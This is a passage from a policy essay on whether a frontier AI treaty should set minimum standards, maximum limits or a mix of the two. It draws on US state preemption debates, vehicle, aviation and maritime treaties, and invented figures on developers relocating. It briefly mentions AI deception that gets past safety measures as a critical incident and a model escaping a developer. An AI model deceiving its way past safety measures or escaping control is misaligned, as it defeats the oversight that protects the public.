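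The arrangement has also made it harder to bring the convention into force. The convention still needs ratifications from three members of the Council of Europe, and any of the 27 EU states could have supplied them. Because the EU is ratifying alone, all three must come from the other 19 members. Under the decision by the Council of the EU, if the EU fails to get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, the Commission should propose that member states join alongside it. But the Conference adopts its rules only after the convention is in force, so this fallback would probably come too late to help bring it into force.

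### What Guterres asked for in Barbados

The Brussels Times reported that on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent and credible oversight. A framework that set only minimum requirements would suit that timetable better than one that also limited how far national laws could go. Governments would still have to agree on what every state must do, but they could leave aside the more divisive question of which additional rules to forbid. Even so, a year is very short compared with the five the Council of Europe needed.

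In September, according to The Brussels Times, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that focuses mainly on self-regulation. If the United States keeps to that approach, it may accept only a treaty minimum that voluntary commitments can satisfy, as the Council of Europe's convention allows for private companies.

Guterres's request for independent oversight goes beyond anything in that convention. Under the convention, each party designates its own oversight bodies, the Conference of the Parties makes non-binding recommendations, and governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. An outside body, such as the proposed International AI Organization, would have to examine national laws itself. A floor would make this somewhat easier, because the body would only need to check that each law meets the common level. Under a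 ceiling, it would also have to look for laws that exceed that level.

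## The case for one rule that no state may exceed

Most people who want a ceiling on AI rules are arguing about the United States, where Congress has repeatedly considered overriding the AI laws of individual states. Their case applies fairly well to a treaty, with the treaty's parties in place of the states. The main difference is that Congress can correct a bad ceiling with one new statute, while treaty parties usually have to negotiate and ratify an amendment.

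### One product, one set of duties

A frontier developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then serves much the same model to customers everywhere at little extra cost. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history published by the Carnegie Endowment, argue that a central rule suits markets like this, while local rules do better where markets differ from place to place and local regulators know them well. They don't support overriding all state AI laws, but they find the case for federal rules strongest in model development. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) drew a similar line in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, arguing that the federal government should regulate the models themselves. Castro (2025), in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, goes further and objects to 50 state rulebooks for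 any general-purpose technology.

Matt Schruers heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, he said that pre-emption was not an end in itself: "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He also worried that states would define AI products differently, and that small firms would withdraw from states where compliance became too hard.

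Conflicting requirements, as in the age-verification example, are a worse problem than differing deadlines. A developer facing a 72-hour deadline in one country and a 24-hour deadline in another can meet both by reporting at hour 20. But it can't comply with both a law that requires it to keep users' records for five years and one that requires it to delete them after one year. A floor gives some protection against such conflicts, because it permits only rules that go further in the same direction as the treaty, but it doesn't prevent duplication. Twenty parties could each add a different safety test, all stricter than the treaty and none in conflict, and the developer would have to run all twenty.

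### Accepting another state's approval

Under mutual recognition, if Japan tests whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, Brazil accepts the result and the developer doesn't have to pay for a second test. Brazil can't accept Japan's approval as sufficient and also insist on a harder test of its own, so drafters who want mutual recognition have to limit the requirements the accepting state may add.

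Governments did this for vehicles in a 1958 agreement. The parties adopt UN regulations on parts such as headlamps, brakes and tyres, each with technical requirements and test methods. A manufacturer takes a new headlamp to one party's approval authority. If it passes, every other party that applies the headlamp regulation must let it onto the market "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking" (United Nations, 2016). This quotation is from the current text, which took effect on 14 September 2017, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement*.

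OICA's *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide by the international carmakers' association, explains that a party may also accept headlamps built to other standards, or have no headlamp requirement at all. But it can't demand anything different from a lamp that has a UN approval. The agreement therefore sets a maximum for national requirements and no minimum. An AI treaty on the same pattern would open every participating market to a model that one party had approved, but it wouldn't oblige any party to keep unapproved models out unless drafters added that duty separately.

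Several features make the arrangement tolerable for governments. Each party chooses which regulations to apply and can drop one with a year's notice. The parties adopt and amend regulations by a four-fifths vote, and the result stands unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so one party can't block a change. A party generally has to accept only approvals granted under the latest version of a regulation. If it finds that an approved product doesn't meet the regulation, it can weigh the danger and ban sales until the manufacturer fixes the fault. If the fault isn't fixed within three months, or six at most, the authority that granted the approval must withdraw it. Four-fifths of the parties can also authorize an exemption for a product based on new technology that the existing rules would exclude.

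A government can ban sales only of products that fail the regulation. If a headlamp meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous, the government has to persuade the others to amend the regulation or give its year's notice. That may be acceptable for headlamps, but a year is a long time for frontier models. At the panel with Schruers, the Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a proposed three-year override of state AI laws.

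Countries do not always respect even this ceiling. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the European tyre makers' organization complained to the UN vehicle forum about extra requirements for tyres that already had UN approval. The forum responded by restating what the agreement says. Associations of car and parts makers supported the complaint, though their own members had not run into the problem. A larger limitation is that the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based, have not joined the agreement. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and could continue to do so under the agreement, but Washington would have to accept foreign approvals for any regulation it chose to apply.

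Mutual recognition also depends on a test that everyone trusts. Schruers himself said that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Until lawmakers define the audit, Brazil would have good reason to want its own test.

### Disguised protection and dominant markets

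A government can also use a safety rule to keep foreign competitors out. It might require every model to pass an evaluation at a national laboratory that serves domestic firms first, or require developers to store a copy of each model on local servers for inspection. A floor would allow both as stricter measures, while a ceiling would forbid them without anyone having to prove a protectionist motive, which governments rarely admit.

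However, a ceiling also forbids stricter national rules that states adopt for honest reasons. A clause against discrimination and disguised trade restrictions, like the one the European Commission applies when a member state asks to keep a stricter law, is a more precise remedy. Enforcing either one requires a judge whom the parties trust, so the fear of protectionism supports such a clause at least as well as it supports a ceiling.

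A related complaint is that one large market can set the rules for everybody. Developers who want to sell one product everywhere may build it to the standard of the strictest important market, and people elsewhere then live under a law they had no vote on. Thierer urged Congress to stop "parochial AI mandates" from reaching beyond the state that adopts them. He was testifying at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, whose full title contrasted a nationwide strategy with "Californication". In a treaty, the EU would be the likelier target. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* argues that the US Constitution already forbids state laws that fragment a subject that needs national uniformity. General international law has no such principle, so the parties would have to agree to one.

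Whether the outsiders lose anything depends on the rule. If the EU required developers to secure their models against theft, people in Kenya would be safer and Kenya would pay very little. The complaint is stronger when the dominant rule is costly and useless. Fu and Phillips-Robins include this concern in their test for federal intervention against a single state, which requires that the state's rule be an outlier, be substantively flawed, and have a real prospect of becoming the national standard.

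### When Congress has overridden the states

In the Carnegie history, that kind of restraint is one of three main reasons Congress has overridden state law on new technologies. The others are to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry and to use federal expertise. Fragmentation was the concern in aviation. Congress created a federal agency in 1958, after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate flight rules, and in 1978 it barred states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services". Expertise was the main reason with medicines and nuclear reactors.

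The expertise argument applies only partly to a treaty. Few governments can evaluate a frontier model themselves, and a shared testing body would mean the others don't have to. But governments could also use that body's results if the treaty set only minimum standards, so the argument supports building a common institution but gives little reason to limit national laws.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also found that Congress does not typically remove state rules without replacing them with a federal rule, and that it rarely takes over a whole policy area. Congress usually acts after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. In September 2025, they thought AI had not reached that point, because most of the 107 state AI laws passed in 2024 dealt with particular uses such as deepfakes. CCIA counted 131 more in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade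 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but that count doesn't show how many of the laws conflict.

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, draws a similar lesson from the history and recommends overriding fairly narrow categories of state law over several years, as problems appear. That is sensible advice for a legislature that meets all year, but treaty drafters may get only one serious chance, which pushes them to decide the scope of a ceiling before they know which national laws will cause trouble.

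The history also suggests that a single rule may not be a light one. Critics have accused both the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation far beyond what safety requires, and a single regulator can hold up a product everywhere.

### When does uniformity buy a stricter rule?

For someone who cares mainly about safety, the most interesting argument for a ceiling is that it can be traded for a stricter common rule. Industry and reluctant governments accept tougher requirements than they otherwise would, and in return states agree not to add their own later.

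American food labels show that trading state rules for strict national ones can work. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own nutrition labels, and food manufacturers, who feared having to meet many different requirements, asked Congress to override state rules. State leaders worried that the federal rules would be weak. Congress wrote strict rules and let the states enforce them but not change them.

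Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that barred all such state rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. Manufacturers had to concede little to get this uniform rule, because the similar laws in Connecticut and Maine would start only if enough other states joined, and experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk.

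The two cases suggest when countries would agree to a stricter rule as a ceiling than as a floor. Suppose the government of a country with many developers will accept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and nothing shorter. If no other party plans a stricter law, a ceiling does not help its developers, because they will face 72 hours everywhere anyway. Now suppose several large markets where they sell are about to adopt deadlines of 24 to 48 hours, each with its own form and definition of an incident. The developers might well prefer a single 36-hour rule with one form, and tell their government so. The common deadline would then be half as long as under a floor, although the country that wanted 24 hours would have to accept a deadline 12 hours longer.

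The trade therefore works only if stricter national laws are already in force or clearly coming, and developers can't avoid them by staying in their home markets. The differences between national laws must also cost those developers more than the stricter common rule would. And the strict governments must be able to reject the deal, since otherwise they might give up their laws for the 72 hours offered from the start.

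The complaint about "Californication" is in tension with another argument for a ceiling, that developers would make concessions in exchange for uniform rules. The complaint assumes that developers already follow the largest market's rule everywhere. If they do, they have little fragmentation to escape and little reason to make concessions. The bargain works best where complying with one strict law doesn't satisfy the others, which is truer of tests and paperwork than of deadlines.

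For frontier AI, the strictest states could benefit from giving up their stricter rules in exchange for a higher common standard, since their own laws can't stop a model from escaping from a developer in a laxer state. This is the most persuasive argument for a ceiling, but it holds only if states actually agree on a higher standard than they would without one.

So far, American politics fits the pattern reasonably well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which offered no general federal safety rule in exchange. By June 2026 more states had passed AI laws, and OpenAI had published a blueprint for federal legislation. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint's "reverse federalism", OpenAI's term for writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information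 Center, who was on the December panel with Schruers, wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that any state had adopted. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats state AI safety laws as temporary and would let a "directionally similar" federal law displace them. Such a law could be much weaker than the state laws it displaced, so the phrase leaves largely open how strong the federal law must be.

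### What airline passengers got in return

The Montreal Convention of 1999 is the clearest example of such a bargain. The text, as printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air* (2004), makes an airline liable for a passenger's death or bodily injury in an accident on board or while boarding or leaving the aircraft. The claimant doesn't have to prove fault. The airline can't exclude or limit its liability for damages up to 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (an International Monetary Fund unit of account). It must also pay all damages above that amount unless it proves that it was not negligent or that a third party was solely to blame. States must require their airlines to carry adequate insurance.

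In return, Article 29 bars other claims, which is why the wheelchair user in *Stott* received no damages. It also rules out punitive damages. Airlines may promise passengers more than the convention requires, but national legislatures can't order them to.

The US Supreme Court explained the reasons for exclusivity in *El Al Israel Airlines, Ltd. v. Tsui Yuan Tseng* (1999), a case about the convention's predecessor, the Warsaw Convention of 1929. Before a 1993 flight to Tel Aviv, security staff at a New York airport searched Tseng and made her lower her jeans to mid-hip. She suffered psychological harm but no bodily injury, so she could not recover under the Warsaw Convention and sued under New York law for assault and false imprisonment. The Court held that the Warsaw Convention barred her claim. It reasoned that the treaty was a compromise in which airlines gave up the power to contract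 out of liability and passengers accepted limits on what they could claim. If local law also applied, passengers physically injured in an emergency landing might face the treaty's cap while those who were only frightened could sue for unlimited damages. The Court added that the treaty excludes local law only within its own subject, so a passenger injured by a faulty escalator in the terminal can still sue under local law.

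Governments raised compensation partly by threatening to leave. The Warsaw limit was worth only about 8,300 dollars. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, and it stayed only after airlines agreed to a limit of 75,000 dollars on flights to, from or through the country. The 1999 text has a better mechanism, which raises the limits with inflation every five years if prices have risen by more than 10%, unless a majority of the parties objects. No parliament has to ratify the change. The threshold that began at 100,000 has been 151,880 since December 2024.

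### Does frontier AI share these features?

Frontier AI resembles both industries in some ways. A few firms sell nearly the same product in many countries, so they have an interest in a single set of duties.

The differences seem more important. Engineers can measure a headlamp's beam, and an approved lamp must stay the same in production, whereas developers keep changing their models after release. Insurers could price airlines' liability using decades of crash records, but no such records exist for catastrophes caused by AI. Each vehicle regulation covers one narrow subject that a government can opt out of, while a general ceiling on frontier safety rules would cover risks that nobody has yet listed.

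The airline convention also limits only what passengers can collect after something goes wrong. It doesn't restrict how strictly a state may make its airlines maintain their engines. Air safety standards fall under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which lets a state depart from the international standards if it notifies the others. So the governments that accepted a ceiling on compensation kept much more freedom over prevention. A treaty that capped frontier AI safety rules would require them to give up that kind of freedom.

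### No ceiling in the published drafts

No published proposal for a frontier AI treaty appears to set an explicit limit on how strict national laws can be. Hoxtell and others call for international coordination to prevent regulatory fragmentation, but setting shared minimum standards is also a form of coordination.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that explicitly sets a floor. It would ban AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation and regulate those in a band below it. Article XI preserves each state's right to regulate systems below the band, add requirements within it, and use criteria other than computation, such as dangerous capabilities.

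*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. A national law with lower caps would comply. The draft also lets states and companies carry out smaller runs "without oversight or approval" from the treaty's technical body. The more natural reading is that this frees such runs only from the international body, though a developer might claim it as a right to train small models whatever national law says. For runs between the two thresholds, American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval at the training site. Either can therefore refuse a run that the developer's own government supports, whereas under the vehicle agreement one party's approval is enough for all.

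## The case for fixing some rules and leaving others open

An AI treaty would have dozens of provisions, and its drafters don't have to treat them all alike. People who favour a mixture of floors and ceilings think drafters should choose between the two for each provision rather than for the whole treaty, because the arguments for floors and for ceilings each apply to only some provisions.

Whether the treaty should fix a rule or let states exceed it depends largely on what a developer would have to change to obey a stricter national version: a box on a form, a filter for users in one country, or the model itself. It also depends on who suffers if the common rule is too weak. Reporting forms and model security are easier to decide than most provisions. Twenty national versions of a reporting form make nobody safer and take up developers' time, so states lose little by giving up their own.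 A weak rule on protecting models from thieves endangers people in every country, so there is little reason to stop a state from requiring its laboratories to be better guarded.

### Drafting devices

The simplest way to fix some rules and leave others open is to divide them by subject, as the EU did when it fixed strict liability for defective products and left contract law to its member states. A treaty could also divide rules by each state's role, giving states different amounts of freedom on the same subject. For instance, the state where a company trains a model might be free to add security requirements, while a state where people only use the model would have to accept the common ones. The developer would then have to follow only one legislature's rules on things it can't vary from country to country.

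A ceiling can also expire, barring stricter national laws for a few years and then becoming a floor unless the parties renew it. If changing or renewing a ceiling requires unanimity, a single government can block the repeal of a permanent ceiling but can also end an expiring one by refusing to renew it. The proposed three-year override of American state AI laws is an expiring ceiling. It would help developers less than a permanent rule, because a state could pass a strict law in the meantime that takes effect the day after the override lapses.

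A treaty can raise its minimum standards on a schedule. It might require incident reports within 96 hours at first, 72 hours after two years and 48 hours after four. Reluctant governments get time to prepare, and strict ones get the later steps without reopening negotiations. The ozone treaty's phase-out dates work this way, as did the timetable for replacing single-hulled oil tankers with double-hulled ones under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Governments could still move faster than MARPOL required. *Vessel-Source Pollution* (Ringbom, 2023) describes how the EU kept MARPOL's standards but shortened the timetable after the tankers *Erika* and *Prestige* sank in European Atlantic waters in 1999 and 2002.

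Drafters can schedule stricter rules in advance when everyone knows what has to go and only the date is in dispute, as with single-hull oil tankers. They can't schedule a test for a danger that nobody has discovered, so adding one later requires an amendment procedure. Under MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, amendments bind every party that doesn't specifically object, so a government that does nothing ends up with the stricter rule.

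### How the law of the sea divides by role

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) is probably the most developed example of a division by role. Every merchant ship is registered in a flag state, whose law applies on board wherever the ship sails. Article 94(5) requires the flag state's rules on construction, equipment and crews to conform to generally accepted international regulations. Under Article 211(2), the flag state's pollution rules must "at least have the same effect" as the international ones. A flag state may set stricter rules for its own ships than the common standard, but not weaker ones.

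International standards on a ship's design, construction, manning and equipment are a minimum for the flag state but a maximum for a coastal state whose waters the ship passes through. The coastal state can regulate traffic, fishing, customs and pollution within 12 nautical miles of its shore. But Article 21(2) lets it apply design, construction, manning or equipment rules to foreign ships in innocent passage (passage that doesn't threaten its peace, good order or security) only if those rules give effect to generally accepted international ones.

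A tanker sailing from Kuwait to Rotterdam passes the coasts of more than a dozen states. To obey one state's rules, its captain can slow down or stop discharging waste for an hour, but can't rebuild the hull or hire new officers on the way. Ringbom calls features like the hull and crew "static" because they follow the ship wherever it goes, and explains that rules about them therefore intrude most on navigation. If every coastal state could set such rules, a ship would have to meet all of them, including the most unusual, to sail the route.

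The convention also sets a minimum standard for flag states. Coastal states gave up the power to demand safe hulls from passing ships, so the flag state must demand them. If it doesn't, other states can't easily do so in its place, because a ship on the high seas is under its flag state's exclusive jurisdiction (Heidar 2026, *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*).

These articles refer to international rules instead of setting the standard themselves. The rules come mostly from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. When the IMO tightens a rule and states generally accept it, the floor and the ceiling rise together without an amendment to the convention. The rules also cover almost all shipping. By June 2021, according to Ringbom, MARPOL's annex on oil bound 160 states with 99% of the world's tonnage.

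The arrangement depends on flag states supervising their ships, and Ringbom describes a widespread lack of trust in them. Many owners use flags of convenience, and few ships visit the waters of their flag state. Heidar, who presides over the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, recalls two cases in which Guinea and Guinea-Bissau argued that they could disregard a foreign ship's nationality because it had no "genuine link" with its flag state. The tribunal rejected the argument both times. A state that has clear grounds to suspect poor supervision may report it under Article 94(6), and the flag state must then investigate. This remedy is weak because the complaint goes to the government that failed to supervise.

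States have more power in their ports, because foreign ships have no general right to enter and the state can attach conditions. Article 211(3) requires states to publish any pollution conditions and send them to the IMO. Ringbom finds it widely accepted that such conditions may cover hulls and equipment, and may go beyond the international rules unless those rules specifically forbid it. The United States used this power to require double hulls after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Mostly large states and regions have set stricter conditions, because ships can avoid a small state's rules by using a neighbour's port. Even so, Ringbom calls the power an important safety valve and observes that even the threat of using it pushes the IMO to act.

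The convention's other exception is much narrower. In the exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from shore, a coastal state can normally apply only the international pollution rules to foreign ships. If an area needs special protection, the state may submit scientific evidence to the IMO, which has 12 months to decide. If the IMO agrees, the state's additional rules take effect for foreign ships 15 months after the submission. These rules may cover discharges and navigation, but can't set design or crewing requirements beyond the international standards.

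### Do AI developers pass the coast or enter the port?

An AI treaty could treat the state where a company develops a model as the flag state, and a state where people use it as a coastal state. The model, along with its training and security, corresponds to the hull, because a developer can't train a separate frontier model for each country. Filters, labels and age checks are more like speed, because a developer can switch them on for users in one country and off for users in another. The flag state's rules on training, testing and security would have to meet a minimum standard. A coastal state could freely regulate features like filters and labels, but couldn't set its own rules for how foreign developers build their models.

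However, a company that sells subscriptions in Brazil is like a ship entering a Brazilian port, not one sailing past. The law of the sea lets states set conditions for entering their ports, and by the same logic Brazil could set conditions on the company, including on the model itself. Drafters who want to take that power away need a further reason, and the most obvious is the cost of duplicate tests. That reason seems sufficient only if the treaty's minimum rules for states where models are developed are strict and someone checks that those states follow them. Otherwise Brazil would depend on a foreign supervisor and have no way to step in if that supervisor failed.

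A port state can act against a single-hulled tanker because the ship breaks the port's rule while it is in port, but the state has less power over what the crew did earlier on the high seas. In the *Norstar* case, Spain arrested a Panamanian tanker in port at Italy's request. The tanker had refuelled luxury yachts on the high seas, and Italy alleged that the fuel had left Italy tax-free on false pretences. As Heidar explains, the tribunal held that a state breaches the freedom of navigation if it extends its criminal and customs laws to lawful activities of foreign ships on the high seas, even if it enforces them only in port.

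Ringbom thinks the ruling goes too far, but the distinction is useful. Brazil has a stronger case for checking whether a model on sale there can help someone make a biological weapon than for punishing the developer over how a laboratory in California trained it.

One maritime rule would transfer easily to an AI treaty. Ringbom notes that under many IMO conventions, parties treat ships from non-parties the same as any others in their ports. With a similar clause, a developer working in a state that never joined the AI treaty would still have to meet its requirements if it wanted customers in states that did.

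### Certificates and departures in aviation

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention makes a similar division more briefly, in a single sentence. States must recognize an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness and its crew's licences from the state that registered it, provided that state's requirements are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the convention. This creates a floor for the registering state and a ceiling on what every other state the aircraft visits can require. France may hold aircraft on its own register to stricter requirements, but it must recognize a Kenyan aircraft's certificate if Kenya's requirements meet the minimum.

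Article 38 then allows exceptions to the minimum standards. A state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks a different rule necessary, may depart from it by immediately notifying the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, which tells all the other states. After an amendment to a standard, a state has 60 days to give notice. The article covers both stricter and laxer rules, but laxer ones can restrict where a state's aircraft may fly. If an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list the shortcomings. Under Article 40, it may then fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. Such aircraft lose their automatic right to recognition, so no court has to punish the state for its laxer rules.

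The convention also addresses people who seek a licence in whichever state grants it most easily. Article 32 lets a state refuse to recognize, for flights above its own territory, a licence that one of its nationals obtained from another state. An AI treaty could apply the same exception to a company that develops a model in one country and has it certified in a laxer one.

Requiring governments to report how their rules differ makes the differences visible but doesn't remove them. States must publish significant departures from ICAO's standards, and ICAO holds operators responsible for knowing about differences in procedures. A developer could learn from a similar public register for AI that one treaty party requires incident reports within 24 hours, but would still have to meet that deadline. The register would also be incomplete if governments didn't report to it, just as EU governments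 mostly fail to send the Commission the required notices about stricter environmental laws.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization modeled on institutions in aviation and shipping. It would certify states rather than firms, by checking whether each state's regulation meets international minimum standards. States could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and the organization could make such a ban a condition of certification. National regulators would deal directly with companies, which eases the worry that inspections would spread a laboratory's secrets.

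Recognition under Article 33 depends on a state meeting the minimum standards, and the proposal would provide an outside judgment on whether it does. If drafters also copied the duty to recognize certificates, high minimum standards would make the resulting limit on national rules easier to accept.

### An illustrative allocation

The allocation below is only an example of how a frontier AI treaty could combine these devices. No government has proposed it, and there is a serious objection to every line.

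| Provision | State where the model is developed | State where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and method of counting computation | Fixed | Fixed |
| Computation threshold | Floor: may cover smaller models | Fixed for foreign developers |
| Form of incident reports | Fixed | Fixed |
| Deadline for incident reports | Floor: 72 hours or less | Floor: 72 hours or less |
| Safety testing | Floor: listed tests, may add others | Must accept results of listed tests, for three years at a time |
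| Licensing | Open | Particular uses only |
| Penalties | Floor: enough to deter | Open, but proportionate |
| Security of model weights | Floor that rises on a schedule | May not demand a copy |

If states define terms differently, the common rules that use those terms will differ too. Suppose a treaty regulates models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer spends 8 × 10^25 on a model's initial training and another 4 × 10^25 on later reinforcement learning. A state that counts both gets 1.2 × 10^26 and regulates the model, while a state that counts only the initial training does not. But fixed definitions may leave something out. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security-policy centre, suggests a list of critical incidents that runs from theft of a model to deception that gets past safety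 measures. Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. Drafters could reduce the problem by fixing the meaning of each term but letting states add new kinds of incident.

The same article describes a rough consensus on a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations. Under the allocation, a developing state could set a lower threshold for its own companies, but a state of use couldn't do so for foreign developers, because the lowest threshold in any large market would then apply to nearly everyone. The drawback is that if the developing state ignores a dangerous small model, people elsewhere can't make its developer test it.

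A single form for incident reports would let developers fill it in once and regulators compare the reports they receive. For the deadline, the treaty can set a minimum standard and let countries require faster reporting, since one early report satisfies every country. New York's RAISE Act already sets a window of about 72 hours, according to GCSP. The risk is that the shortest deadline would then apply everywhere in practice, when the engineers who understand an accident should spend the first day stopping it rather than writing about it. If early reports turn out to be mostly wrong or late, drafters would have good reason to make the deadline uniform as well.

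Dividing duties by role matters most for safety testing. The developing state would require the listed tests before release and could add more. States of use would accept the results unless they had clear grounds to doubt them, as Article 217(3) of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for ships' certificates. They could still check local uses, such as medical advice in Portuguese. GCSP calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement among the major powers, though a June 2026 US executive order makes it voluntary, with up to 30 days of government access. The main objection is that no test has everyone's trust yet, so the testing duty in the table expires unless the parties renew it.

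Licensing means that a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. The June order rejects mandatory licensing, so a floor requiring it would probably keep the United States out, while a ceiling forbidding it would prohibit approval systems that other governments may want. The allocation therefore lets states where models are developed choose whether to require licences. States where models are used could license particular uses, such as running a power grid, but couldn't require another licence for the model itself. This is the weakest line in the table, because licensing is the only instrument there that can stop a dangerous model before anyone builds it. If licensing is left open, the development state with the loosest rules decides for everyone whether such a model gets built.

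The law of the sea requires flag states to set penalties "adequate in severity" to discourage violations (Article 217(8)) but gives no figures. An AI treaty could do the same, because legal systems punish companies in very different ways, and a developer can avoid every country's fines by obeying the rules. But a government could use an enormous fine for a trivial mistake to drive out foreign competitors. The law of the sea guards against this by forbidding discrimination and, in most cases, allowing only fines for pollution by foreign ships. An AI treaty would also need to require that fines be proportionate to the violation, because a fine alone can ruin a company.

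Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Because security takes time to build and attackers keep improving, the treaty's security floor should rise on a schedule. A ceiling that stopped states from demanding copies for inspection would also make models safer, because thieves could steal a copy from the state that held it. The strongest objection to the floor is that a duty to guard weights makes no sense for developers who publish them on purpose, unless it amounts to a ban on publishing. Governments that encourage open release would refuse to sign such a ban, so drafters would have to settle that dispute before they could write the floor.

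### Which provision does a national law fall under?

Fixing some rules and leaving others open creates disputes about where the boundary lies, and American law on oil tankers shows how long they can last. One part of a federal act lets states add rules for local waters that don't conflict with federal ones, while another part bars them from adding any rules on the design, operation and crews of tankers. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska, the state of Washington wrote its own tanker rules, and Intertanko, an association of tanker owners, sued. In 1996, 13 governments warned the United States in a diplomatic note that different rules within one country would create confusion.

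A district court upheld all the rules, and an appeals court upheld all but one. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down four more and sent the others back to the lower courts. The Court classed Washington's requirement that crews be proficient in English as a personnel qualification, which only the federal government may set, though the rule might seem to concern safe navigation in Puget Sound. It also struck down a rule that ships report certain accidents that had happened anywhere in the world, because Congress intended the Coast Guard's regulations to be the only source of a ship's reporting duties.

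The U.S. Supreme Court sorted such rules by asking whether conditions peculiar to one waterway justified the rule and whether a tanker would have to change its conduct elsewhere to obey it. The same test would help with AI. Suppose a state where an AI system is used requires every developer to have an on-call safety team that speaks the local language. The state could call this part of incident reporting, and the developer could call it a staffing rule for a foreign laboratory. The rule should stand if a few people in a local office are enough to satisfy it, because it then has little effect abroad. But if it dictates who works in the laboratory, it should be left to the state where the system is developed.

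The objection is fair, but neither pure model avoids such disputes, as the long arguments over the first Product Liability Directive showed. A mixture has more boundaries, so it would probably cause more disputes, but each dispute would put less of a state's AI law at risk. Whichever model the drafters choose, trade agreements can add their own tests, as the food-safety rules do.

Careful drafting can prevent some of the disputes. The treaty could list its ceilings and make everything else a floor, and it could state which provision prevails when a national law falls under two. It could also require states to name the relevant provision when they notify a stricter law. Savings clauses need particular care. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 had two, which preserved the power of US states to impose additional liability, requirements and penalties. The appeals court relied on them to uphold Washington's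 tanker rules, but the Supreme Court confined them to liability and compensation, the subject of the part of the act that contained them. Congress could have prevented that argument with one sentence saying which rules the clauses covered.

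## Would AI developers move from stricter states to laxer ones?

A treaty that sets only minimum standards lets one party demand more of its AI developers than its neighbours demand of theirs. Those developers might then move to a state with weaker rules and supply the same models to everyone from there. The risk depends mostly on whether the stricter rules cover training or sales. A developer can avoid a country's rules on training by training its models elsewhere, and some seem to do this already because of copyright law. To avoid rules on what it sells in a country, it would have to give up its customers there. No frontier developer appears to have moved because of an AI safety law, but few such laws have been in force for long.

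### When moving pays

A company gains by moving if what it saves under laxer rules exceeds the cost of the move plus the business it loses by leaving.

In this invented example, a developer in state A spends $300 million a year complying with A's strict AI rules and would spend $100 million a year in state B. Moving would cost a one-time $600 million, which covers new premises, replacing staff who refuse to go and the delay to its next model. The developer would also lose $40 million a year in profit on contracts with A's government, which buys only from domestic firms. It compares staying with moving over five years.

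If A's rules cover only models developed on its territory, moving to B saves $200 million a year, or $1 billion over the five years. The move costs $800 million in all, so the developer leaves.

Now suppose A has a market-access rule, which applies to every model offered to customers in A, wherever the developer trained it. A developer that moves to B but keeps selling in A still has to pay most of its compliance costs. Of the $200 million yearly difference between A and B, say $180 million pays for tests and reports that A requires from anyone who sells there, and only $20 million comes from having premises in A. Moving now saves $100 million over five years and still costs $800 million.

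| Invented figures, five years, $ millions | Saved on compliance | Moving cost | Lost business | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development rule: move to B | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | +200 |
| Market-access rule: move to B, keep selling in A | 100 | 600 | 200 | −700 |
| Market-access rule: stay in A, stop selling there | 900 | 0 | 2,500 | −1,600 |

The developer can also avoid the market-access rule by no longer selling in A, without moving anybody. In the table, it makes $500 million a year from customers there, so withdrawing would lose it money, but withdrawing would pay if it made less than $180 million a year from them. A small strict state with a market-access rule is therefore more likely to lose access to products than to lose developers.

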